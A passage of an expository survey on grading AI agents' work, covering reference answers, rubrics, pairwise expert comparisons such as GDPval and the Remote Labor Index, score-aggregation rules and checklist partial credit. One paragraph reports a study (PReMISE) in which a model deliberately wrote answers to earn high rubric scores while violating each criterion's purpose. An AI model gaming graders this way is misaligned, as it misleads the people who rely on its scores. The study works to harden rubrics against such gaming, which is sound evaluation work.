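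Eight of 12 designs met their targets, and they didn't all look alike. One target was a reduction of 18 decibels over a wide band. A design with four layers of C-shaped resonators exceeded it by 10.0 decibels, and a pair of cavities the agent drew without a template exceeded it by 2.1 decibels. Using either design as the model answer would have meant marking down the other. A third design resembled the first, with two layers of C-shaped resonators, but missed the target by 0.9 decibels.

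The agent's figures differed from the recomputed ones by at most 1.4 decibels, so it had reported its results honestly. But recomputing on a finer mesh catches only numerical errors. The simulation is two-dimensional and assumes that no energy is lost, and a design could pass by relying on those simplifications. The simulation also doesn't show whether anyone could manufacture the array. An evaluator who uses a simulation instead of a reference design therefore needs to check the simulation's assumptions too.

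### Required and incidental behavior in code

Software benchmarks already run the submitted code, but their tests can still favor one solution. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) criticize SWE-bench for this in *Position*, a paper on coding benchmarks. The tests for each task come from the patch (code change) that originally fixed the bug, so they can depend on certain functions existing and taking certain inputs. An agent that fixes the bug but reorganizes those functions may fail.

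Gorinova and colleagues argue that such tests are fair only when the brief leaves the agent no real choice about the implementation. SWE-bench tasks come closer to this than most software work because they were chosen to be clearly described bugs with clean fixes. Developers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between architectures, and a single patch is a poor standard for judging that work. Code can also pass all the tests while duplicating existing functions or ignoring the project's conventions.

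They propose tests that several kinds of solution can pass. If a benchmark keeps a reference patch, its creators should declare which behaviors are required and which are incidental. Suppose a program crashes when a user uploads an empty file, and the reference patch adds a function called `check_size` that shows the message "File is empty". A fix is required to prevent the crash and tell the user what went wrong. The function's name and the exact message are incidental, unless another program depends on them. The declaration works like the marks on an annotated reference, but it covers the program's behavior as well as field values, so it can accept a different design.

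The paper's argument is stronger than its evidence. Its main complaint is that SWE-bench rejects valid fixes, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. It cites studies in which 31% of passing patches got through because the tests were too weak, and 7.8% failed other tests that the developers had written, but these are cases of faulty work passing. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, a vendor in this field. They acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the hard part, which is to describe what a system should do precisely enough for an automated grader without also prescribing how.

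### The same checklist for both answers

Legal summaries and clinical notes can't be checked by running them, and a grader with only a rubric may not know which facts are correct. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines a rubric with a reference. Its 1,050 examples cover 11 professional tasks, and each task has its own checklist of between 5 and 41 items. For a summary of a court case, the items include the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought.

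A language model extracts everything relevant to each item from both the agent's summary and the expert's. A judge then compares the two extracts item by item, so differences in order, style and length no longer matter.

The judge checks whether each summary in a pair contains everything in the other. Suppose the expert's summary says that the plaintiff wants damages and a court order, while the agent's mentions only damages. The item counts toward precision because the expert's summary contains everything the agent wrote, but it doesn't count toward recall because the agent's summary omits the court order. An item is fully accurate only if it passes both checks.

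The best of the 11 models tested had an average F1 of 26.8%, although models produced content for over 67% of the required items. These models are now old, but the gap shows why a checklist should test more than whether an answer mentions a topic. For example, a summary that names the wrong remedy would pass a check that only required it to mention remedies.

This method suits facts that every good answer should share, but works less well for design choices. Suppose a checklist for the slow database included an item on how readers reach the copies. The extract from the reference would be "through two weighted records", and the extract from answer A would be "through a managed cluster". The judge would find that neither contains the other, and A would fail the item. The checklist removes differences in presentation, but correctness still depends on the expert's choice.

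### How the expert's answer gets back in

A rubric can also contain the expert's own solution without anyone noticing. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi et al., 2026) reproduces a task in abstract algebra in which the agent must evaluate a certain mathematical object explicitly. One criterion requires the agent to prove that a function called γ has a certain property, either directly or through a second function, *i*. The brief mentions neither function, so an agent couldn't know that it had to prove anything about them.

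Looram and colleagues show a submission that all five judges on a panel of large models failed, but the judges were all applying the same criterion. One judge's stated reasons included its use of the symbol ω instead of γ. The submission mostly restated definitions, so it may have deserved to fail anyway.

Even careful rubrics include choices that others would make differently. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the papers in PaperBench would be "no less valid" than theirs. A score on the benchmark therefore measures success under one reasonable account of what matters in each paper.

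Requirements are hardest to tell apart from preferences when the brief doesn't mention them. ResearchRubrics includes implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect. For example, a report on a medical treatment should mention side effects even if nobody asked. Failures to meet implicit requirements or to connect information from different sources made up 45–50% of all failures. Most of the missed implicit criteria were optional, so some of these failures may reflect the rubric writers' taste more than the agents' weaknesses. A second expert who hasn't seen the rubric could help separate requirements from preferences by listing what a good answer needs. Points on that list that also appear in the rubric are more likely to be real requirements.

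### Errors nobody thought to list

Experts also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. The five database requirements don't include preserving the customer's existing data. Answer A replaces the main database, so a version of it that started with an empty cluster would pass. An engineer reviewing that version would object at once, but might never have thought to include data preservation in a rubric.

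In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks, and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning. They graded both versions with the original rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

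The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. If we count a tie as half a win, the original answer won about 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. On HealthBench Professional, which averages only about two criteria per question, the result was close to chance. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, an answer with a hundredfold overdose gets almost the same score as the safe one.

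Rubrics were better at catching errors that physicians could foresee, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They often missed wrong doses and thresholds, because an answer can mention a drug that the rubric writer never considered. Criteria specific to the question distinguished the two versions better than general ones such as "the answer is accurate", which leave the grader to find the error without help.

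Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged many real ones, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. The second searched for evidence on every claim in the answer. In pairs that had tied, the search identified the inserted error as a claim to check in 89% of cases and found it unsupported in 88% of those. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified the original answers.

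A rubric can also reward an answer for including more material. On ResearchRubrics, longer reports by two of the three agents scored somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score. The longer reports may contain more useful information, or the judge may prefer length, and Sharma and colleagues can't separate the two. An evaluator could test for a preference for length by adding irrelevant material to a report and grading it again.

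### Grading contracts

Another weakness is that grading rules are often scattered through prompts and code. AsymmetryZero, by Looram and colleagues, collects them in an "evaluation contract" that contains the brief, any files the agent receives, the criteria and the score needed to pass. Each criterion has a weight and a grading method, either an exact comparison or a panel of model judges. The contract is the same for chat models and agents, and the results record every judge's vote on every criterion. When an agent fails, its developers can see which requirement it missed and dispute that requirement if it is unreasonable.

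Suppose the database contract gives requirement 5 a weight of 40 and the others 15 each, with a pass mark of 70. Answer B scores 60 and fails. But a set-up that Terraform can't deploy could meet the other four requirements on paper, score 85 and pass. Anyone who reads the contract can spot this mistake, which would be invisible in a judge's overall impression. Making deployment a gate would fix it, because an answer that can't be deployed would then fail whatever its score.

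Judges can still interpret written criteria differently. When Looram and colleagues kept the contracts fixed and replaced five large judges with five small ones, the two panels' majority verdicts agreed on 76% to 90% of criteria, depending on which agent had done the work. Looram and colleagues also concede that the framework is only as reliable as its contracts.

Evaluators therefore have to test a contract before relying on it. Vidgen and colleagues had experts write a model answer for every APEX-Agents task and grade it against the rubric. This checks that at least one good answer can pass. Experts who hadn't worked on the tasks then did 96 of the 480 from scratch. This is a better check for hidden preferences, because these experts didn't know which solution the rubric's author had in mind. This check found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or task details in 10% of the tasks, and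 the team applied the fixes across the rest of the benchmark.

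## Comparing the agent's work with an expert's work side by side

Experts who forget to list a requirement may still notice when a piece of work violates it. Evaluators can take advantage of this by showing an expert two finished pieces of work, one from the agent and one from a human professional, and asking which is better. The professional's work is then a competitor, not a target. A blind pairwise comparison of this kind has four steps:

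1. A professional does the task and hands in the result, called the deliverable.
2. The agent does the same task with the same brief and files.
3. The evaluators remove names and labels that would identify either author.
4. Another professional in the same field studies the brief and both deliverables, then picks the better one or calls a tie.

In the slow-database task, answer A no longer loses marks for being a multi-region cluster. It could even win, because the weighted records in the reference send some readers to a distant replica. Answer B is harder to judge correctly because it looks almost the same as the reference. An engineer who skims both might call a tie, although B doesn't help any readers.

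### From verdicts to a win rate

Suppose an agent wins 90 of 220 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 110. With a tie counted as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons = (90 + 10) / 220 = 45.5%

Wins alone would give the agent 40.9%, and wins plus ties would give it 50.0%. The experts would score 59.1% under the second rule, so the agent's 50.0% would not mean parity. Readers therefore need to know which rule a benchmark uses. The public leaderboard for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, reports both figures, according to the research group Epoch AI.

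We can calculate a confidence interval by scoring each comparison 1 for an agent win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean score, or 95/220 − 0.4545² = 0.225. The standard deviation is its square root, 0.475, and dividing that by √220 gives a standard error of 0.032. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate, from 39.2% to 51.7%. Because this range includes 50%, the agent may be as good as the experts, but it may also be clearly worse.

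The calculation assumes 220 different tasks. With nine verdicts on each task, evaluators have 1,980 verdicts, and the same formula gives a margin of 2.1 points instead of 6.3. That is too narrow if verdicts on the same task tend to go the same way. It is safer to average the verdicts within each task, then calculate the interval from the 220 averages.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, in fields including law, nursing and real estate.

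Professionals in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the deliverables. They averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected. At least three people reviewed each task. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the deliverable may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a video or an engineering drawing.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation ranked the unlabeled deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task for each model.

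The blinding was imperfect because the models' work contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because removing them would have meant changing the work. The clues could have influenced graders who dislike or admire AI.

Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the humans 65.7% of the time. Two people choosing verdicts at random, in the proportions of the worked example above, would agree 51% of the time. Correcting the 70.8% for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.41. One grader's verdict on one task is therefore weak evidence, and the benchmark depends on averaging many verdicts.

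At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's latest figures, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), are 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement doesn't include GDPval results. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has scored models as recent as November 2026 on a variant called GDPval-AA. It reports Elo ratings, which rank the models against each other but don't measure how often they beat a professional.

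### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from freelance projects. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering these and adding projects from elsewhere, they had 240, including product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and audio edits. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price for doing a project was $633.

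Graders compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. They choose from three verdicts:

1. The agent's work falls short of the professional's, so that a client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

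Three people grade each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects with verdict 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics for each project but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The professional's deliverable also shows how much imperfection the client tolerated. If it has a minor flaw, graders are told not to penalize the agent for a similar one.

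Unlike GDPval's graders, the graders in this comparison know which deliverable is the professional's, so any prejudice for or against AI can affect their verdict.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The completion rates were too low to separate the agents, so graders also compared the agents' deliverables with each other. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons.

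Graders agreed on 94.4% of automation verdicts, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The audits by Mazeika and colleagues are more informative. They rechecked every deliverable that graders had accepted, and two of the researchers also regraded 50 random projects and found no good work among the rejections. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score.

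Scores have risen here too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from a better set-up, since agents now get up to 24 hours per project, professional design software, and a second agent that criticizes drafts. The spending limit has also risen from $30 to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

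The most recent *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Those scores correspond to 51, 50 and 43 completed projects out of 240, so the top two differ by one project. The page reports no confidence intervals, but sampling error alone gives the top score a margin of about five percentage points either way.

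### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A stricter standard in the Remote Labor Index probably doesn't explain the gap, because that benchmark can accept work slightly worse than the professional's if a client would, and the same work would lose on GDPval.

Length doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The freelance projects are longer on average, and win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones.

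The most likely explanation is the type of work. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture and game development, where finding mistakes requires looking at the result or trying it out. Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents they tested often failed to check and fix such work, but did better at audio editing, image creation and report writing. The benchmark also excludes content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the 21% does not estimate the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

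### What a preference leaves out

Developers can't learn what to fix from a lost comparison, as they can from a failed rubric item, unless graders write down their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons graders gave in GDPval and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

Graders can also give too much weight to appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1's launch win rates by file type: 14% for plain text, 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Different occupations produce different files, so layout may explain only part of that gap. There is more direct evidence from a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting problems. Without the prompt, over half of its PDFs contained stray black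 squares. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised the win rate by five percentage points, but it also covered the correctness of the content, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the pictures could easily have missed the flaws in the 3D model.

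The result also depends on the professional the agent is compared with. If the professional did poor work, an agent can win with work that nobody should use, and the same agent would lose to a better professional. The professionals in GDPval may also have had an advantage, since they wrote tasks based on work they had already done. Evaluators could check how much the choice of professional matters by having a second professional do each task and counting how often that person beats the first.

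Finally, the method takes a lot of expert time. Nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, at an hour apiece, come to about 2,000 hours per model, or one person's working year. Graders can save some of this time by ranking several models' work together. Graders for the Remote Labor Index spend less time, 11 minutes on average, and stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as agents' work improves and the flaws get harder to spot.

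### Why winning half the time isn't enough

A win rate counts every loss equally, so an agent that loses because its slides are slightly dull gets the same score as one that loses because it recommended fraud.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals rate how serious the failures were in a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new rater preferred GPT-5's work.

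Suppose an agent wins half of its comparisons and its losses are as severe as GPT-5's. Out of 100 tasks, it loses 50, of which 13 are unfit for use and 1.5 are catastrophic. A company that used all this work unchecked would save at most $36,100 in professionals' time, at GDPval's average of $361 per task. If each catastrophe cost more than about $24,000, the company would lose money even before it dealt with the 13 unusable deliverables. Another agent with the same win rate might lose only on layout and be safe to use.

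A higher win rate reduces the risk only if catastrophes also become rarer. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, it would still cause about one catastrophe in every 220 tasks. Professionals also make terrible mistakes, but the severity ratings covered only GPT-5's work, so we can't tell whether professionals make fewer.

Having a professional check everything uses up most of the time saved. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional who reviewed GPT-5's work and redid whatever fell short would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. By the same formula, a 50% win rate would raise that to about 1.3. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because they assume the professional redoes all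 the losing work, including what was good enough to use.

Jobs also involve more than finishing tasks that someone else has defined. GDPval's briefs explain what to produce and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems to become more useful as their scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

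## Combining partial successes into one score

When graders have checked an artifact against its criteria, the evaluator still has to turn their verdicts into a score. Depending on the rule, the same verdicts can produce nearly full marks or zero. These are the main rules, where *s* is the credit for one criterion (from 0 to 1) and *w* is its weight:

- Weighted mean: *M* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*
- All-or-nothing: 1 if the work meets every criterion, otherwise 0
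- Threshold: 1 if *M* reaches a pass mark *t*, otherwise 0
- Gate then score: 0 if the work fails the gate, otherwise *M* over the remaining criteria
- Cap: *M*, but no more than *c* if the work has a fatal flaw
- Half for finishing: ½ × the share of checkpoints passed, plus ½ if the agent passed them all
- Position between a baseline and a reference: (*y* − *y*₀) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*₀), where *y* is the agent's result, *y*₀ the baseline's and *y*ᵣ the reference's

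*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed if the agent meets at least 60% of the criteria. If the agent meets fewer, a simulated user tells it which criteria it failed and lets it try again. An agent that meets exactly 60% gets no feedback on the criteria it failed.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), which set agents office tasks in a simulated software company, based half the credit for each task on the agent's checkpoint score and gave the other half only if the agent completed the whole task. An agent's average score is therefore midway between its mean checkpoint score and its full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it earns full marks.

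The baseline rule suits results that a program can measure, such as speed. *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from the AI testing organization METR, gave agents a starting solution to improve. That solution scored 0 and an expert reference scored 1. If the starting program takes 60 seconds and the reference takes 20, a program that takes 30 seconds scores (60 − 30)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. One that takes 15 seconds scores 1.125, so an agent gets credit for beating the expert.

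### A good file that doesn't run

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the submitted file runs. Submission X meets the other nine, but its file doesn't run. Submission Y meets six criteria, including having a file that runs.

| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate: the file must run | 0 | 0.56 |
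| Cap of 0.4 if the file doesn't run | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Half for finishing | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Position between a baseline that meets 3 criteria and a reference that meets 10 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Y scores 0.56 under the gate because running earns no credit of its own, which leaves five criteria met out of nine.

Only the gate and the cap put Y ahead. An evaluator could try to do the same by giving the running criterion a larger weight *w* and leaving the others at 1. X then scores 9/(9 + *w*) and Y scores (5 + *w*)/(9 + *w*), so Y leads once *w* is above 4. But even with a weight of 10, X still gets 0.47 for a file that doesn't run. Lowering X's score to 0.1 requires a weight of 81, and Y then scores 0.96 despite failing four of the ten criteria.

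Whether X deserves 0.9 or 0 depends on why it doesn't run. If a bracket is missing, the work is nearly finished, because an engineer can fix it in a minute. If the design can't work at all, the nine criteria it meets are worth little. An evaluator could settle this by asking how long an expert would need to repair the work. If the task takes 400 minutes from scratch, X has saved 97.5% of the work if it needs 10 minutes of repair, but only 5% if it needs 380. Doing this for every submission would take too much expert time, but trying it on a sample would show whether a gate is too harsh.

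### Caps and non-compensation rules

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that a model judge applies to answers on many subjects. It uses seven kinds of edit to make a rubric harder to exploit, and two of these limit how far an answer's strengths can make up for a serious failure.

A maximum-score cap limits the score an answer can get if it has a specified flaw. In one example, a judge scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5 but can give no more than 2 if the answer contains a verifiably false claim.

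A non-compensation rule instead sets a minimum for a core criterion. If correctness scores below 3, the overall score can't exceed 2, whatever the other scores are. An answer that gets 1 for correctness and 5 on each of four other criteria would average 4.2, but the rule lowers its overall score to 2.

Caps are gentler than gates because bad answers can still score differently below the cap. But both make the total depend heavily on one verdict. If two judges disagree about whether a claim is false, one may score the answer 5 and the other 2.

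To test the edits, Roy and colleagues had a model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of attempts succeeded, meaning that they got a high score and a second model confirmed the violation. With the edited rubrics, 36.0% did. Agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519). These figures cover all seven kinds of edit, so the separate contribution of caps and non-compensation rules is unknown. The test also used single responses, whereas an agent's output can contain many files with different flaws.

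### Agents' Last Exam

Gates matter most in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 professionals in fields from manufacturing to music. The professionals submit projects that once took them days or weeks, with the input files, the expected result and a way to score it. Reviewers accept each proposal or send it back for revision. Engineers turn accepted proposals into runnable tasks and test them. A committee of experts then checks that the reference is correct, the brief contains enough information and the tolerances are neither too narrow nor too generous.

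The collection had 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields when the paper appeared, although 323 were still waiting for quality control. Only 150 are public, and keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on them. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and retire old ones.

The agent works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the professional programs installed. It reads from one folder and writes its results to another. The expert's reference files are in a third folder that the agent can't open. When the agent stops, a script written for that task compares its results with the reference, or checks them against a rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 1.

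Most of these scripts return 0 immediately if a reference file is missing. Sun and colleagues say this prevents a faulty set-up from inflating scores. But it also makes a mistake by the evaluators look like a failure by the agent.

The most common scoring pattern is a gate followed by a quality score. In one task, the agent programs a machine that cuts a part to shape. The script first simulates the cutting, and the agent gets 0 if the tool collides with anything. Otherwise the script samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures how far they are from the reference part:

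score = 0.7 × share within 0.3 mm + 0.3 × share within 2 mm

A point within 0.3 mm counts in both shares, so it gets full credit, while a point between 0.3 and 2 mm away gets 30% credit. If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 98% are within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.29 = 0.85. The gate makes sense here because a collision could wreck a real machine.

The gate in a music task is harder to defend. The agent has to transcribe an orchestral recording and hand in a printable score, a digital file of the notes and a screenshot of the notation program. If any of the three is missing, the script gives the agent 0 without checking the notes, so even a perfect transcription would score 0 without the screenshot. In the run that Sun and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.7 exported the file of notes but apparently not the other two items, so its score of 0 doesn't measure how well it transcribed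 the music.

### Deterministic checks and what they exclude

Sun and colleagues avoid model judges wherever a program can grade the work. If the only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks right, they redesign the task or drop it. Their reasons are that a new version of the judge could change the rankings, that a general question is too vague to separate nearly correct work from correct work, and that anyone can rerun a program on saved results without paying for a model.

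Programs grade 93.2% of the workflows in the public tasks. The other 6.8%, mostly visual or creative tasks such as rendered scenes, use a model judge. The judge answers narrow yes/no questions, and a program combines the answers. One question is whether a window shows the orange, sun-like circle that identifies a particular game engine. Other questions are less precise, such as whether a texture's placement is "correct enough to pass", which leaves the standard up to the model.

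The preference for programs also affects which tasks the benchmark contains. Sun and colleagues give "design a role-playing game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing objective to check. Their suitable version asks the agent to reproduce an existing game in a named engine. This is much easier to grade but removes most of the valid alternatives, so an agent that designed a better game would fail. High scores on such tasks are good evidence that an agent can produce a specified result with professional software, but weaker evidence that it can choose a good design.

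### Mean scores and full passes

Suppose a steady agent gets 0.7 on every task, and an erratic agent gets 1 on 60% of tasks and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Full-pass rate | 0% | 60% |
| Half for finishing | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.6 | 100% | 60% |
| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.75 | 0% | 60% |

The steady agent has a higher mean score but fully passes fewer tasks than the erratic agent. The erratic agent is better for a company that can only use finished work, provided someone can easily tell its good results from its bad ones. A company whose staff can complete the missing 30% of each task may prefer the steady agent.

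A milder version of this reversal occurred in the first results from *Agents' Last Exam*. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in full with OpenAI's Codex, slightly more than the 23.0% it passed with ALE-Claw, a simple harness the researchers had written. But ALE-Claw had the higher mean score at all three difficulty levels. On the hardest level, Codex had a mean score of 11.2% even though it passed no tasks in full.

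Scores have risen since then. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for version 1.1. The last column below is the mean score on tasks that were not fully passed. It is calculated from the other two columns as (*m* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the full-pass rate and *m* is the mean score on all tasks.

| Model | Full-pass rate | Mean score | Mean on tasks without a full pass |
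|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.2% | 63.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (in Codex) | 29.5% | 58.9% | 42% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on both measures, but it fully completes fewer than half of the tasks, even though its mean score makes it look as if it does over three-quarters of the work.

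GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above MiniMax M3.1 Flash by tasks passed but below it by mean score. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 122 tasks, of which Sol would have passed 37 and MiniMax 36. That difference is negligible, but MiniMax's mean score is 10.5 points higher. Sol may have failed more gates, or its unfinished work may have been worse, but we can't determine which from the averages.

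Results from different versions of *Agents' Last Exam* aren't comparable. An archived leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark lists GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% for full passes and 59.3% for mean score. The same model in the same harness now scores 42.6% and 73.1%, so changes to the benchmark probably account for much of the apparent progress.

When tasks have many criteria, the mean score is normally much higher than the full-pass rate. If an agent meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, its mean score is 0.95 but it meets all ten criteria on only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of tasks. With 20 criteria, the full-pass rate falls to 36%. An evaluator can lower the full-pass rate by splitting the same requirements into smaller ones, without any change in the agent's work. In practice, errors often occur together, which makes the drop smaller.

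### Finding differences between failed runs

Many existing benchmarks record only whether a run passed. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, add partial scores to such benchmarks afterwards. They mainly use SkillsBench, which tests whether agents do better when they have a "skill", a package of instructions for a certain kind of work. Their method has five steps:

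1. People write general rules for checklist items. They do this once, not for every task.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the rules to a task's brief and official tests, and writes a checklist. It doesn't see any agent's run or a reference solution. Each item has to quote the brief, and a program checks that the quotation is real.
3. GPT-5.4-mini reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Tool outputs and displayed files count as evidence, but the agent's own claims don't.
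4. The score is the number of "yes" items divided by the number of "yes" and "no" items.
5. A separate script can then add the official result. For a failed run, it adds one unmet item, so a score of 9/9 becomes 9/10.

The 87 tasks in SkillsBench produced 713 items, with a median of eight per task. Existing tests already covered 82.3% of the items.

Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs with the same task and set-up, except that only one run in each pair had the skill. In 879 pairs, both runs failed, so their official results were the same, but their partial scores often differed. In two of these pairs, both on the same sales-analysis task, the run with the skill scored 0.478 higher in one and 0.278 lower in the other.

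Across all 879 pairs, the score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Qin and colleagues treat these changes as hidden effects of the skills, but random variation between runs would also produce about as many rises as falls. Comparing pairs of runs that both lacked the skill would show how much of the change is due to chance.

The evidence that the scores measure progress is moderately good. A run that passed the official tests had a 0.689 chance of scoring higher than one that failed, compared with 0.619 when the same judge gave each run a single overall mark. These scores exclude the official result, so the comparison isn't circular. However, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, −0.002 to 0.118, just includes zero.

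The checklist scores also matched human preferences between two runs more often than the overall mark did (73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3%). These preferences came from five annotators, who assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks. The correlation between the checklist scores and the annotators' ratings of progress was only 0.38, but the annotators didn't agree closely with each other either.

Logs are a weak basis for either kind of judgment. The annotators gave failed runs an average of 7.9 out of 10 and successful runs 8.9, probably because the log often doesn't show what is wrong with the final file. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs mentioned earlier, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. Of 74 pairs containing one successful and one failed run, 58 had tied scores.

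Abstentions can also inflate a score. If the judge marks two items "yes" and abstains on six, the run gets 2/2. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide, 25% in this case. Counting abstentions as failures would have separated successful and failed runs more clearly, but they rejected this because missing evidence doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

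The judge also makes mistakes when evidence is available. In 218 tests, Qin and colleagues replaced the evidence for a "yes" with a plausible but incorrect value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" or "abstain" 78.1% of the time, so it still accepted the wrong value in about one case in five.

### Are the steps equal in size?

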